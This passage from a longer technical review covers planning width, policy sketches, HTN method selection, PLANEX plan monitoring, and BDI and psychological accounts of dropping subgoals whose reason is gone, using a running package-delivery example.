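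Dropping so many states can make the search miss the goal, but IW(k) finds a shortest plan if the problem has width k. The width is the smallest k for which there is a chain of fact combinations, each with at most k facts, that meets three conditions. The first combination is true at the start. Any shortest plan for one combination can be extended by one action into a shortest plan for the next. Any shortest plan for the last combination is also a shortest plan for the whole problem. Problems that take at most one action have width 0.

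Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, work out the width of several block-stacking problems in which picking up a block and putting it down are separate actions:

- **Clearing a block has width 1.** The chain is "holding the top block", "top block on the table", "holding the next block" and so on. Each link is a single fact.
- **Placing one block on another has width 2.** Suppose both blocks are buried in different towers. Both must be clear just before the final move, but a shortest plan for clearing one leaves the other tower alone. The chain therefore needs pairs, such as "the first block is clear and the agent is holding a block from the second tower".
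- **The full domain has unbounded width.** If the width had a fixed limit, IW(k) would find a shortest plan for every block-stacking problem in polynomial time. Finding shortest plans in this domain is NP-hard, so this is impossible unless P = NP.

Most individual goals in planning benchmarks seem to have low width. Lipovetzky and Geffner split benchmark problems from 37 domains into 37,921 problems with one goal each, and ran IW(k) with increasing k until it found a plan. Averaged across domains, k = 1 was enough for 37% of the problems and k = 2 for another 51%. The procedure solved 34,627 problems, compared with 8,762 for breadth-first search and 34,849 for a search guided by estimated distances to the goal. More than half of the problems came from a single easy domain, so the averages across domains are more informative than these totals. There were clear exceptions, such as Barman, where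 a robot mixes cocktails and 91% of the goals needed a k above 2.

In logistics, delivering a single package has a width of at most 2, however many cities there are. The width can grow when there are several goals. Bonet and Geffner show this with a simpler delivery problem, in which an agent walks around a grid and carries packages, one at a time, to a target cell. With one package the width is 2, but it grows without limit as packages are added, because the search has to keep track of all the packages already delivered, and a combination of k facts can record the positions of at most k packages.

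### Policy sketches

Bonet and Geffner's policy sketches divide such problems into parts of low width. A sketch consists of rules about features, which are numbers or true-or-false values that the planner can compute from any state. Let H mean that the agent is holding a package, and let u be the number of undelivered packages. This sketch solves the grid problem:

pick-up rule: {not H, u > 0} → {H}

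delivery rule: {H, u > 0} → {not H, u decreases}

The left side of each rule describes the current state, and the right side describes how the features should change. Features that the right side leaves out must keep their values. Any state that meets these conditions counts as the next subgoal. The rules do not specify which package to pick up or how to walk there. The planner runs an IW search until it reaches a subgoal or the top-level goal. It continues from each subgoal without going back to an earlier one.

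The delivery rule can apply only a limited number of times, because it decreases u and neither rule increases u. The pick-up rule can apply only once before each delivery. The sketch therefore cannot send the planner into a loop. Bonet and Geffner describe an algorithm that checks for such loops using only the rules, without looking at any particular problem.

The more a sketch specifies, the less the planner has to search:

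| Rules in the sketch | Width with one package | Width with any number |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | unbounded |
| deliver another package | 2 | 2 |
| pick up a package; deliver another package | 1 | 1 |
| the same, plus moving closer to a package or to the target | 0 | 0 |

With five packages on a grid of ten by ten cells, there are 606 possible facts and about a trillion states. A sketch whose only rule is to deliver another package leaves five searches, which together expand at most 1.8 million states. Adding the pick-up rule leaves ten searches, which together expand at most 6,060. At width 0, every subgoal is one action away, so the sketch is a complete policy and the planner only has to look one step ahead.

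A sketch with few rules also adapts more easily than a detailed method. If someone builds a road between the two cities, a sketch whose only rule is to deliver another package lets the search find the trip by road, but SHOP still uses the flight specified in its method.

Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2021), in *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains*, wrote sketches by hand for seven benchmark domains. The planner solved all 285 problems using these sketches. A version that achieved one top-level goal after another solved 82, and the general-purpose planner LAMA solved 253. The comparison with LAMA is uneven because the sketches contain knowledge that LAMA lacks. In Floortile, for example, robots paint a floor and can block their own way with wet tiles. The sketch includes a feature that is true only while the remaining tiles can still be painted,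 so its designers had already solved the hardest part of the problem.

### Learning a sketch

A program can also learn sketches from small examples. In *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width*, Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022) give their learner a domain, some small training problems and a width limit. The learner generates hundreds of candidate features from the domain's vocabulary and passes them to a logic solver, which looks for the simplest sketch of at most six rules. From every state that can still lead to the goal, the sketch must offer a subgoal that a search of the chosen width can reach. It must also avoid cycles and dead ends. The learner starts with an empty sketch and keeps adding the smallest training problem that the current sketch fails on, until it fails on none.

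The learner found sketches of width 1 for all nine domains in the study:

- clearing a block, and placing one block on another
- Delivery, the grid problem described above
- Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms
- Miconic, where a lift carries passengers
- Childsnack, where a kitchen makes sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten
- Spanner, where a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts
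- Reward and Visitall, where an agent has to reach particular cells on a grid

Learning needed at most three training problems per domain, which together had no more than 792 states. Drexler and colleagues tested the sketches on 30 larger problems per domain. The width-1 sketches solved all 270, while LAMA solved 218 and failed on every Spanner problem. However, in Gripper and in clearing a block, the sketches produced plans about three times as long as those of the other planners. Learning could also be slow, taking more than two and a half days on 32 processor cores for the Childsnack sketch.

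### Does a sketch store worth?

The rules contain no value for holding a package. But they do treat some changes as progress, and because the sketch has no cycles, these changes put states in order. Drexler and colleagues themselves call this a "preference ordering". For the two-rule sketch, it is even possible to write the order as a number:

subgoals remaining = 2u − h

Here h is 1 if the agent is holding an undelivered package and 0 otherwise. With three undelivered packages and empty hands, six subgoals remain. Picking up a package leaves five, and delivering that package leaves four. Anyone who has the sketch can work out these numbers, so leaving them out of the rules doesn't by itself make a sketch different from a table of values.

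The numbers nevertheless resemble a cost-to-go more than stored worth, because u depends on the current orders. If the customers cancel every order, u becomes zero and neither rule applies. The agent then has no reason to pick up a package, so it passes the devaluation test. In the value table from the first section, the airport's number stayed the same whatever the next order was.

This only works if the features refer to the current goal. In the Gripper training problems, the robot always had to carry the balls from room A to room B. The learned width-1 sketch has a rule that treats any reduction in the number of balls in room A as progress. If that feature refers to room A itself rather than to whichever room the balls have to leave, the rule would still count removing balls from room A as progress when a new goal requires them to stay there. It would then act much like a stored subgoal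 value. A sketch is reliable only for the family of problems it was made for, and the training problems could not have revealed the mistake because their goal never varied.

Features can also implicitly encode a table of values. If one feature gives the exact distance from each state to the goal, the single rule "reduce the distance" solves every solvable problem without search, but computing the feature may be as hard as planning. Drexler and colleagues rule this out by allowing only features that take little computation. Korf similarly pointed out that in Rubik's Cube, subgoals of the form "one move closer to the solution" never have to be undone, but recognising them takes either a blind search or a table of all the states.

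Values can help in learning a sketch even if the planner doesn't need them afterwards. *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aichmüller and Geffner, 2024) trains a neural network to choose subgoals from the states an IW search can reach. A second function, trained alongside it, estimates how many subgoals remain, which is again a cost-to-go. On new problems, the first function chooses subgoals without the second. It solved 10 of 40 logistics problems when the searches had width 1, and all 40 when they had width 2. The training counts subgoals but not the actions between them, so it doesn't favor a nearby package over a distant one.

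Bonet and Geffner suggest that intrinsic rewards, which designers give a learning agent for intermediate steps, should capture the same kind of subgoal structure. An agent trained this way could end up storing the subgoal values that a sketch avoids, since it would be rewarded for picking up a package as well as for delivering it.

### Where search stays expensive

Stored decompositions can't make every domain easy. If a sketch has bounded width, no cycles and features that are quick to compute, the planner can solve every problem in the domain in polynomial time. Domains too hard for any polynomial-time algorithm therefore have no such sketch, as Drexler and colleagues point out. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is PSPACE-complete, so it almost certainly has none. Even with a single box to place, 27% of the Sokoban problems in Lipovetzky and Geffner's experiment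 needed a k above 2.

The Tower of Hanoi takes a lot of computation for a different reason. Bonet and Geffner give nine rules that solve it for any odd number of disks, and every subgoal is a single move away. The planner hardly has to search, but with n disks it still has to make 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The amount of search a planner needs can also depend on whether the plan has to be the shortest. In the blocks world, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. This takes little search, but the plan may not be the shortest, and finding the shortest is NP-hard. A planner that needs short plans, or that works in a domain like Sokoban, has to compare many alternatives, and estimates of how many moves remain can help it decide which to try first.

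## Where estimates of worth return: choosing between methods

When several methods apply to a task, a planner meant to find short or resource-efficient plans needs a basis for choosing one method over the others, and the methods themselves don't provide it.

Suppose a delivery company can send packages from city A to city B by road or by plane. A haulier charges 30 euros per package and delivers the next day. A chartered plane costs 100 euros per flight, however many packages it carries, and arrives the same day. For a single ordinary package, the road is the better choice. But if an urgent package also has to arrive today, the plane must fly anyway, and the ordinary package can travel on it at no extra cost. Sending both by plane costs 100 euros, compared with 130 if the ordinary package goes by road.

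The ordinary package is the same in both situations, and both methods apply to it in each. Which method is better depends on the other tasks on the list.

### The order of the methods

SHOP tries methods in the order their author wrote them. If the road comes first, its plan for the two packages costs 130 euros. If the plane comes first, its plan charters a plane even for a single ordinary package. Both plans work, so SHOP doesn't backtrack to look for a cheaper one.

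A designer can give SHOP2 more detailed advice as if-then-else rules. For example, a rule could choose the plane if an urgent package is going to the same city today, and the road otherwise. This rule fails when four ordinary packages are waiting, because four trips by road cost 120 euros and one flight costs 100. Höller, Bercher and colleagues (2020) point out in *HTN Planning as Heuristic Progression Search* that SHOP2 does not estimate the distance to a goal, so the designer has to foresee every scenario and write advice for it.

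Like GPS's difference ordering, the method order is a preference that a person sets in advance and the planner keeps between runs. It ranks ways of doing a task, so it has no effect unless that task is on the list.

### Computing a cost-to-go for the present tasks

A planner can instead estimate how much work the current task list still requires. Classical planning has many heuristics for estimating the distance to a goal state, but HTN problems usually don't specify one. Höller and colleagues therefore translate the HTN problem into a simpler classical problem. Each method becomes an extra action that marks a task as done once all the method's subtasks are marked as done. The goal is to have every task on the current list marked as done.

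The new problem is easier because the planner may insert actions that no method calls for, ignore the order of subtasks, and count a task only once even if it occurs several times. In the paper's example, a truck at A has to fetch a package from C and take it to D, and all roads lead through B. The real search takes six actions and five method applications, or 11 steps in total. The paper's solution to the new problem takes ten, because "get the truck to B" counts for both journeys.

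The planner uses a standard heuristic to estimate the length of a solution to the simplified problem, without solving it in full. It repeats the estimate during the search as the state and the task list change, and does not use these estimates after the run. In the problem with two packages, the estimate covers both deliveries. If the actions include their prices, the heuristic can count the shared flight once, and the search can then favor putting the ordinary package on the plane.

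Planners can also do well without such estimates. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, report that the planner HyperTensioN won the first international HTN competition in 2020 with no explicit heuristic, but few planners of the kind Höller and colleagues describe took part. Höller (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning*, reports that the method based on classical heuristics outperformed the 2020 participants, and in the 2023 competition, planners with these heuristics won every track for totally ordered problems.

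### Learned values for methods

Computing an estimate for every state takes time, so a planner might instead learn from experience which methods turn out well. In 2010, Hogg, Kuter and Muñoz-Avila, in *Learning Methods to Generate Good Plans*, extended HTN-MAKER to do this. Their planner, Q-SHOP, has a stored value Q(t, m) for using method m on task t, and it chooses the applicable method with the highest value. The learning programs update the value after each decomposition:

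Q(t, m) ← Q(t, m) + (R − Q(t, m)) / (k + 1)

R is the total reward from decomposing the task, and k is the number of times the learner has already seen the method used, so the method's value is its average reward so far. In the experiments, each action had a reward of −1. If a delivery between cities takes nine actions when the vehicles are in place and twelve when they have to come back first, its method would have a value of −10.5 after one delivery of each kind.

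The values leave out the state, because a planning domain usually has too many states to store a value for each. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge that which method is better may depend on the state. In the example with two packages, suppose that the reward is minus the cost and that the plane was already flying in 80% of past cases. The plane then has an average value of −20 and the road −30, so Q-SHOP always chooses the plane, even if it has to charter one for a single ordinary package. If the plane was already flying in only half the cases, its average value is −50 and Q-SHOP always chooses the road.

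More specific methods would help. One method, with a value of 0, could apply only if a flight is already booked, and another, with a value of −100, only if no flight is booked yet. But Q-SHOP plans tasks in order, so it makes the right choice only if the urgent delivery comes first.

Hogg and colleagues learned methods from 600 problems and refined the values on another 600, choosing methods at random so that each would be tried. In the blocks world, Q-SHOP then found a shortest plan for all but 3 of 420 test problems. Without refinement, its plans were on average 13.3% longer than the shortest, hardly better than SHOP with the same methods and no values (13.6%). In a satellite domain, the plans were 7.6% longer than the shortest, and refinement made no difference. They attribute this to the fixed order of the tasks, which often made a shortest plan impossible.

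Q-SHOP's learned values are close to stored subgoal values. If the company starts to care about speed instead of money, the old values still favor cheap methods until the learner has enough new experience. But the values rate only ways of making a delivery. Without a package for city B, Q-SHOP has no task that would lead it to the airport, however high the plane method's value is.

### Programs that estimate distance

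A stored estimate can take the state into account if the planner stores a way of calculating it. Meneguzzi and colleagues had nine language models write Python programs that take the current state and the remaining tasks and estimate how many actions are left. Each prompt included a description of the domain, its smallest and largest benchmark problems, and an example program for another domain.

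Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote a program for Depots, a domain in which hoists and trucks move stacks of crates. The program estimates that putting a crate on its target takes no actions if the crate is already there, two if it is at the right place but on the wrong surface, and five if it is at another place. It adds four actions for each crate in the way. With this program, the planner solved all 30 Depots problems.

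Meneguzzi and colleagues compared the generated programs with two general heuristics in the same planner. One, TDG, adds up the cheapest way of doing each remaining task without looking at the state. The other counts landmarks, which are facts or tasks that every solution must include. They also ran PANDA, a separate planner that uses the heuristics of Höller and colleagues. The table shows how many problems each solved within 30 minutes:

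| Domain | Problems | TDG | Landmarks | Generated, chosen in advance | Generated, best afterwards | PANDA, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 20 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Blocks world | 30 | 20 | 30 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Depots | 30 | 23 | 27 | 26 | 30 | 27 |
| Robot | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 20 |
| Rover | 30 | 30 | 16 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
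| Lamps | 30 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 180 | 132 | 130 | 143 | 155 | 153 |

"Chosen in advance" means that the researchers fixed one language model and one search algorithm per domain after trying them on the smallest problem. Even this column somewhat overstates performance, because it counts the best of that model's programs on each problem. Only 482 of the 928 generated programs solved any problem. The others often failed because they misused the planner's interface, a mistake that more recent language models would probably make less often.

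The programs helped most where the amount of work a task requires depends on the state. In Barman, many tasks have a method that does nothing if the task is already complete. TDG's estimate is always based on this method because it requires the least work, so it misses most of the work that remains. Search with the best generated programs expanded 98% fewer nodes there. In the Towers of Hanoi domain, at most one method applies in any state, so an estimate can't help choose between methods.

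### What the estimates are tied to

| Estimate | What it depends on | Kept between runs? | If the goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP's method order | the task at hand | yes | no effect unless the same task comes up |
| cost-to-go in Höller and colleagues' planner | the state and all remaining tasks | no | the planner computes it again |
| Q-SHOP's method values | the task at hand | yes | no effect unless the same task comes up |
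| generated programs | the state and all remaining tasks | the program, but not its results | the program computes new results |

All of these estimates are conditional on a task. An estimate can stop reflecting that task when a learner treats a subtask separately from the task it belongs to. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives the example of a robot that has to leave a room through one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. MAXQ learns each subtask's values without regard to context, so that different tasks can share them. For the subtask "leave the room", both doors are equally good, so the robot takes the nearer one. But the goal is two steps from the upper door and six from the lower one. If the robot starts three steps from the upper door and two from the lower, it walks eight steps instead of five.

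The programmer can correct this by giving the doors values of −2 and −6, which makes the robot take the best route. However, these values are right only for this goal. If someone moves the goal next to the lower door and the stored values stay the same, the robot may still detour through the upper door. An algorithm that Dean and Lin published in 1995 can find suitable values for a new goal by guessing them, solving the problem and correcting the guess. But it has to solve the problem repeatedly, and Dietterich notes that this is not always faster than ignoring the subtasks and solving the original problem directly.

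### Uncertain outcomes

Storing values becomes more attractive when recomputing them takes more computation, as it does when actions can fail. Regression rules out a flight that bad weather could divert, so a planner that allows some risk has to weigh each method's cost against its chance of success.

*Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) presents UPOM, a planner that uses simulation to choose between methods. To assess a method, UPOM simulates it many times, drawing a random outcome for each action and choosing a method for each subtask, and averages the results. It simulates promising methods more often, but also returns to those it has rarely tried. Because UPOM compares the methods itself, whoever writes them doesn't have to rank them.

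The planner also needs a measure of how good a result is, and Patra and colleagues use two. The success ratio is the chance that a method works, and efficiency is one divided by the method's cost, or zero if it fails. Suppose one method always works and costs 10, while another works 80% of the time and costs 4. The first has a success ratio of 1 and an efficiency of 0.1. The second has a success ratio of 0.8 and an expected efficiency of 0.2. A stored ranking would always put the same method first, whereas UPOM can switch between the two measures.

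Patra and colleagues tested UPOM in five simulated robot domains. Five simulations per decision were enough to make the robots more efficient, and going beyond 250 brought no significant further gain. They also trained a neural network to predict how well a method would do, so that UPOM could cut its simulations short. This version used 50 short simulations per decision and took about 88% less computation than one with 1,000 simulations of unlimited length. In four of the domains, it was still more efficient than acting without planning.

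UPOM's full simulations include the remaining steps of the larger task, but the network's input omits them because they would have made the input much bigger. The network may therefore recommend a method that suits the subtask but makes the next step harder, as in the example of the robot choosing a door.

### Goals that cannot all be met

Suppose two urgent packages are waiting and the plane has room for only one. No plan delivers both today, so regression and SHOP fail, and neither indicates which package to leave behind. To choose, the planner needs to know how much each delivery matters.

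Such values belong to the top-level goals, and whoever sets the task can supply them for each run. If failing to deliver one package costs 500 euros and failing to deliver the other costs 200, the planner can calculate that the first should get the only place on the plane. If the penalties are reversed the next day, the planner can calculate the new decision from them, so it does not have to store a value for being on the plane.

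Working out which packages to choose can take a long time. With 40 packages of different sizes, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible selections. A fixed rule such as "medicine first" avoids the search, but it gives the wrong choice if the medicine is only for restocking a warehouse and another package contains a part for a broken ambulance. Patra and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not suit problems that require this much comparison, and recommend specialised scheduling tools.

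Tasks can also interfere when the agent is able to complete them all. The robots in Patra and colleagues' experiments sometimes had two top-level tasks at once, but UPOM assessed methods for only one at a time. In two of the five domains, more simulation barely improved efficiency or even slightly reduced it. Tests with only one task confirmed that interference was the likely cause. Even a freshly computed value can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a method if the calculation leaves out the agent's other tasks.

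### Tasks without a final state

A delivery company's work never ends, so a planner has no final state from which to regress. Once the day's deliveries are done, no order determines where the truck should wait. Suppose 70% of orders start at the airport and 30% at the post office, and the drive between them takes ten minutes. A truck that waits at the airport drives three minutes on average to reach its next package, and one that waits at the post office drives seven. It is therefore worth having the truck at the airport, although no current order requires it.

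An agent could learn this as a stored value for being at the airport, but that value could persist after the airport had closed. Alternatively, the agent could store the forecast about where orders start and use it each evening to decide where to wait. Once it learned of the closure and corrected the forecast, it would no longer have a reason to wait at the airport.

This takes more computation, because the agent has to simulate many possible days. UPOM does not do this. Its simulations leave out events that have not yet happened, even though tasks arrived at random times in the experiments. Any simulation of endless work also has to stop somewhere, and the planner must assign a value, even if it is zero, to whatever comes after. If later rewards count for less, the planner can simulate far enough ahead that the rest matters little. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and the same reward at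 every step, the remainder falls below 1% of the total only after about 460 steps. A shorter simulation with a learned estimate at the end takes much less computation. The estimate can still respond to a change of plans if its inputs include the current orders and the forecast.

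## Dropping a subgoal when its reason is gone

A planner that derives its subgoals afresh for each order drops the subgoal of getting to the airport as soon as the next order is for an address across town. But if a customer cancels while the truck is on the road, the planner has already finished its work, and the program that carries out the plan determines whether the truck turns round.

### PLANEX

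*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX, the program that executed STRIPS plans. The robot's actions could fail in real rooms and its sensors could be wrong, so PLANEX could not simply work through the list of actions.

PLANEX first computes a kernel for each point in the plan. A kernel contains the facts that must be true at that point for the rest of the plan to work. The last kernel contains the facts that complete the task, and PLANEX derives the others by regressing these facts through the finished plan. If each leg of the delivery counts as one action and the vehicles stand ready, the kernels are:

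| Kernel | Fact that must be true | What PLANEX does if this is the latest true kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | package at the address in B | stops |
| 3 | package at airport B | trucks it to the address |
| 2 | package at airport A | flies it to airport B |
| 1 | package at post office A | trucks it to airport A |

Before every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the last to the first and acts on the first one that is true. If a colleague has already taken the package to airport A, PLANEX skips the truck journey. SHOP could skip it only with a termination method. If the truck leaves without the package, kernel 1 is still true and PLANEX repeats the journey. If the plane lands in a third city, no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS again. It gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, so a short plan that gets the package back to airport B is enough.

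Fikes describes how he expected the robot to carry out a task of pushing three boxes together. The robot's model has the first box in the wrong place, leaves out another box and shows a closed door as open. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into the unknown one, photographs it and adds it to the model. PLANEX repeats the action. This time the robot finds nothing where the first box should be, takes another picture and discovers that the box is already next to the second one. PLANEX therefore skips the push and sends the robot to fetch the third box, but the door is closed. STRIPS finds a five-action detour through another room, and PLANEX then returns to the original plan for the final push.

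In the 1972 version, which works from triangle tables, Fikes and colleagues let PLANEX substitute other objects while the plan is running. In their example, a robot has to push a box to a window so that it can climb up and close the window. If another box is already there, PLANEX uses that one. Checking the plan from the end also corrects some of STRIPS's mistakes. In the light-switch plan, the robot climbs on a box and off again before pushing it. The conditions for pushing the box already hold when the robot reaches it, so PLANEX would leave out the climb.

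PLANEX thus drops a subgoal when its purpose is already served, but it has no test for whether anyone still wants the task done. Each pass through the algorithm in the 1971 paper ends in success, another action or a call for a new plan. If the customer cancels while the package is at the post office, kernel 1 is still true, so PLANEX sends the truck to the airport unless someone intervenes from outside.

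### Goals that come with a reason

The missing test is part of a theory of intention that Cohen and Levesque published in 1990 as *Intention is choice with commitment*. They wanted to make explicit when an agent may drop a goal. An agent that gives up at every difficulty achieves little, and one that never gives up wastes its effort. In their theory, an agent with a persistent goal keeps it until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible. A relativized persistent goal adds a further condition, which names the reason for the goal. The agent may drop goal *g*, held for reason *m*, when it believes any of the following:

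- *g* is true
- *g* will never be true
- *m* is false

Their example is a robot that goes to the fridge because its owner wants a beer. If the owner changes their mind, the robot should stop, even though it could still easily fetch the beer. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe an agent that has only the first two conditions as fanatically committed.

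In the delivery example, the agent would have the goal "package at the address in B" because the customer wants it there, and the subgoal "package at airport A" because of that delivery goal. Cancelling the order removes the reason for the delivery goal, and dropping that goal removes the reason for the subgoal. Causal links in a partial-order plan record similar dependencies, but they end at the top-level goal and don't record why the agent has it.

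The theory does not supply the reasons. If the agent records "there is a flight today" as its reason for going to the airport, it will still go after the customer has cancelled. The agent also has to learn of the cancellation before it drops the subgoal, because all three conditions concern what it believes.

### Plan libraries with and without the last condition

Cohen and Levesque's theory influenced the design of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view of intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to. Many BDI agents have a library of plans that resemble HTN methods. Each plan has a trigger, a condition for using it, and a list of actions and subgoals. Unlike SHOP, these agents usually start acting before they have worked out the whole plan, and they choose a plan for each subgoal when they reach it.

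AgentSpeak, a well-known language for programming such agents, has no built-in way to state why an agent has a goal. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, show how to add this with ordinary AgentSpeak plans. A programmer chooses one of several patterns, and a preprocessor writes the necessary rules:

| Commitment | Drops the goal when achieved | When impossible | When the reason is gone |
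|---|---|---|---|
| blind | yes | no | no |
| single-minded | yes | yes | no |
| relativized | yes | no | yes |
| open-minded | yes | yes | yes |

The last column needs only one extra rule, which drops the goal once the agent no longer believes the reason for it. In the patterns, dropping a goal this way counts as a success, while dropping it because it is impossible counts as a failure. After a success, the plan that needed the goal continues with its next step, but after a failure that plan fails too, and the agent may look for an alternative.

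So it matters which goal the reason is attached to. Suppose the programmer attaches "the customer wants the package" only to the subgoal of getting it to airport A. When the customer cancels, the agent drops this subgoal, counts it as a success, and goes on to fly the package. If the programmer attaches the reason to the whole delivery instead, the agent drops the delivery and every subgoal it is working on.

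Losing its reason can be the only way a goal ends. Hübner and colleagues program a museum robot to patrol at night. No plan or observation ever makes "patrol" true, so the robot can't achieve the goal. It keeps patrolling until it no longer believes it is night.

In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham (2007) look at subgoals that have become less useful than an alternative. For example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for a can of soda, but the soda has sold out. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst, while an agent written in the later languages CAN or CANPLAN may wait indefinitely for more soda, even though the shop has bottled water. CAN and CANPLAN agents keep a goal until it succeeds or meets a stated failure condition, even if the goal is only a means to another one.

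Sardina and Padgham's own language, CANPLAN2, lets the agent switch to water. A goal in this language has three parts:

goal = (success condition, program, failure condition)

Each subgoal is nested inside the program of the goal it serves, so it needs no separately stated reason. At the end of every cycle, the agent checks the success and failure conditions of all its active goals and drops a subgoal when the goal above it succeeds or fails. It can also abandon a stuck subgoal if it has another way to achieve the higher goal.

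A top-level goal has no goal above it, so the programmer has to put "the customer has cancelled" into its failure condition. This is easy to forget, because CANPLAN2 has separate rules for when an agent should adopt a goal. In Sardina and Padgham's example, a robot may start cleaning when it isn't busy and the room is dirty. If it becomes busy later, it stops because "has work" is also the goal's failure condition. The adoption rule alone would not make it stop.

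### Habits that store no value

All of these agents stop pursuing a subgoal once they believe that a programmed stopping condition holds. People sometimes continue even when they have the relevant belief. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks towards the usual entrance of an office building despite knowing that the entrance is closed for renovation. The familiar surroundings trigger the walk, and knowing about the closure affects it only when the professor reaches the barrier.

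Psychologists have often explained such habits by stored values, like those in the delivery agent's value table. In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a model in which habits have no values at all. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the model stores a habit strength H, which it updates after every action:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ c(a) − H(s, a) ]

Here c(a) is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for all others, and α sets the speed of learning. The formula has the same form as the update for a value function, but it contains no reward, so taking an action strengthens it regardless of the outcome.

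Suppose the delivery agent sees a package at the post office and drives to the airport, with α at 0.1 and all strengths starting at zero. The habit has a strength of 0.65 after ten trips and 0.99 after fifty. If the orders from city B then stop, the habit stays just as strong, because the formula has no term for the orders. A wasted trip lowered the value of airport B in the value table, but here it makes the habit slightly stronger. The habit weakens only if the agent does something else in the same situation. Ten deliveries across town would lower its strength to 0.35.

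Something else must therefore choose the action at first, and later override the habit. In Miller and colleagues' model, a planning system does this by working out what each action leads to, and an arbiter gives habits more influence as they grow stronger. They tested the model on what *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* calls the classic devaluation effect. After moderate training, rodents press a lever less once they stop wanting the food it delivers, but after extensive training they keep pressing it as often as before. Miller and colleagues' simulated animals did the same, although their habits had never stored a value for the food.

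Models with stored values also reproduce this result, so reproducing it does not show that animals' habits work this way. Some separate evidence does support an effect of repetition. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* finds that people tend to repeat sequences of actions regardless of past rewards, and that planning influences their choices less as they repeat them.

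An agent can fail a devaluation test even if it doesn't store the value of its subgoals. Both Moose and the model by Miller and colleagues store fixed routines, and neither stores how good it is to be at the airport. They differ only in what triggers a routine. Cancelling the order stops Moose's routines, but the habit in Miller and colleagues' model still starts when the agent sees a package.

A trigger can also include the agent's estimate of its circumstances. In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) simulate a rat in a maze with food in one of four places. The rat first plans its route, then stores how well each route scored so that it can skip some or all of the planning on later runs. After twenty runs, the food moves. If the rat recognises the change, it can return to planning; otherwise it keeps running to the old place. The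 stored scores do less harm if the rat also tracks where the food is likely to be.

### Stored sequences launched by a planner

In Miller and colleagues' account, habits compete with planning over each action. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose instead that planning controls behaviour and habits are action sequences it can start. Someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road starts a "crossing the road" sequence, which consists of walking to the crossing, looking left and walking across. The person does not evaluate each step, and the planning system takes over again on the other side.

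Dezfouli and Balleine tested this on fifteen people, who each played 270 rounds of a game. In each round, the player pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines, then pressed one of the same two keys to play it. One key brought up machine 1 70% of the time and machine 2 otherwise, and the other did the reverse. On each machine, each key won money with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities changed from time to time.

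The informative rounds are those in which a player presses the first key, unexpectedly gets machine 2, and wins. A player who plans should then press the second key, because machine 2 now looks promising, while a player who repeats whatever was rewarded should press the first key again. The participants did some of both.

Researchers had usually explained this mixture by combining planning with stored values for single actions. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that a planner could also produce the mixture if it treats "first key, then second key" as one unit and has learned that this unit wins. They also predict that a player who starts a winning sequence again should press the same second key as before, even if a different machine appears, for which last round's win is no guide.

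The results fit this prediction. When the machine had changed, players tended to repeat the second press only if they had won the previous round and had repeated the first press. This tendency was clear only when the second press came within about 0.44 seconds. Players were faster when they completed the sequence than when they broke it off. Dezfouli and Balleine fitted eight models of each kind to all the choices and estimated a 99% probability that the sequence models were the better family.

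For the delivery agent, such a system would limit the damage from a cancelled order. If the order is cancelled before the truck leaves, the planner has no reason to start the sequence. If it is cancelled while the truck is on its way, the truck may finish the sequence unless the planner interrupts it. Shorter sequences would lead to fewer wasted journeys but require more planning.

This depends on a planner choosing the sequences. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out stored values for whole sequences. An agent that starts "deliver by air" because that sequence has a high stored value would still have the problem of pursuing a subgoal after its reason is gone.

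### Do habits store values or sequences?

In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) noted that the two explanations are hard to separate because the game has only two outcomes. A player acting out of habit needs to remember only that a sequence ended in a win, not which machine came up in between.

Morris and Cushman therefore changed the rewards to a scale from −5 to 5. With so many possible outcomes, it is easier to remember where the points came from, such as pressing the left key on the yellow machine. A planner that remembers this will choose whichever first press usually leads to the yellow machine, even if it considers whole sequences. It should not favour a first press that led there by accident. If people still favour that press, they must be storing values for single actions.

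In both of their experiments, people still favoured such presses and also showed signs of using sequences. Morris and Cushman conclude that people use stored values and sequences at once, which contradicts Dezfouli and Balleine's suggestion that sequences are enough to explain habits. However, they assume that actions chosen by stored value are what psychologists mean by habits, and acknowledge that Miller and colleagues dispute this. If Miller and colleagues are right, the experiments show that people store values for actions, but people use those values in some kind of unplanned behaviour other than habit.

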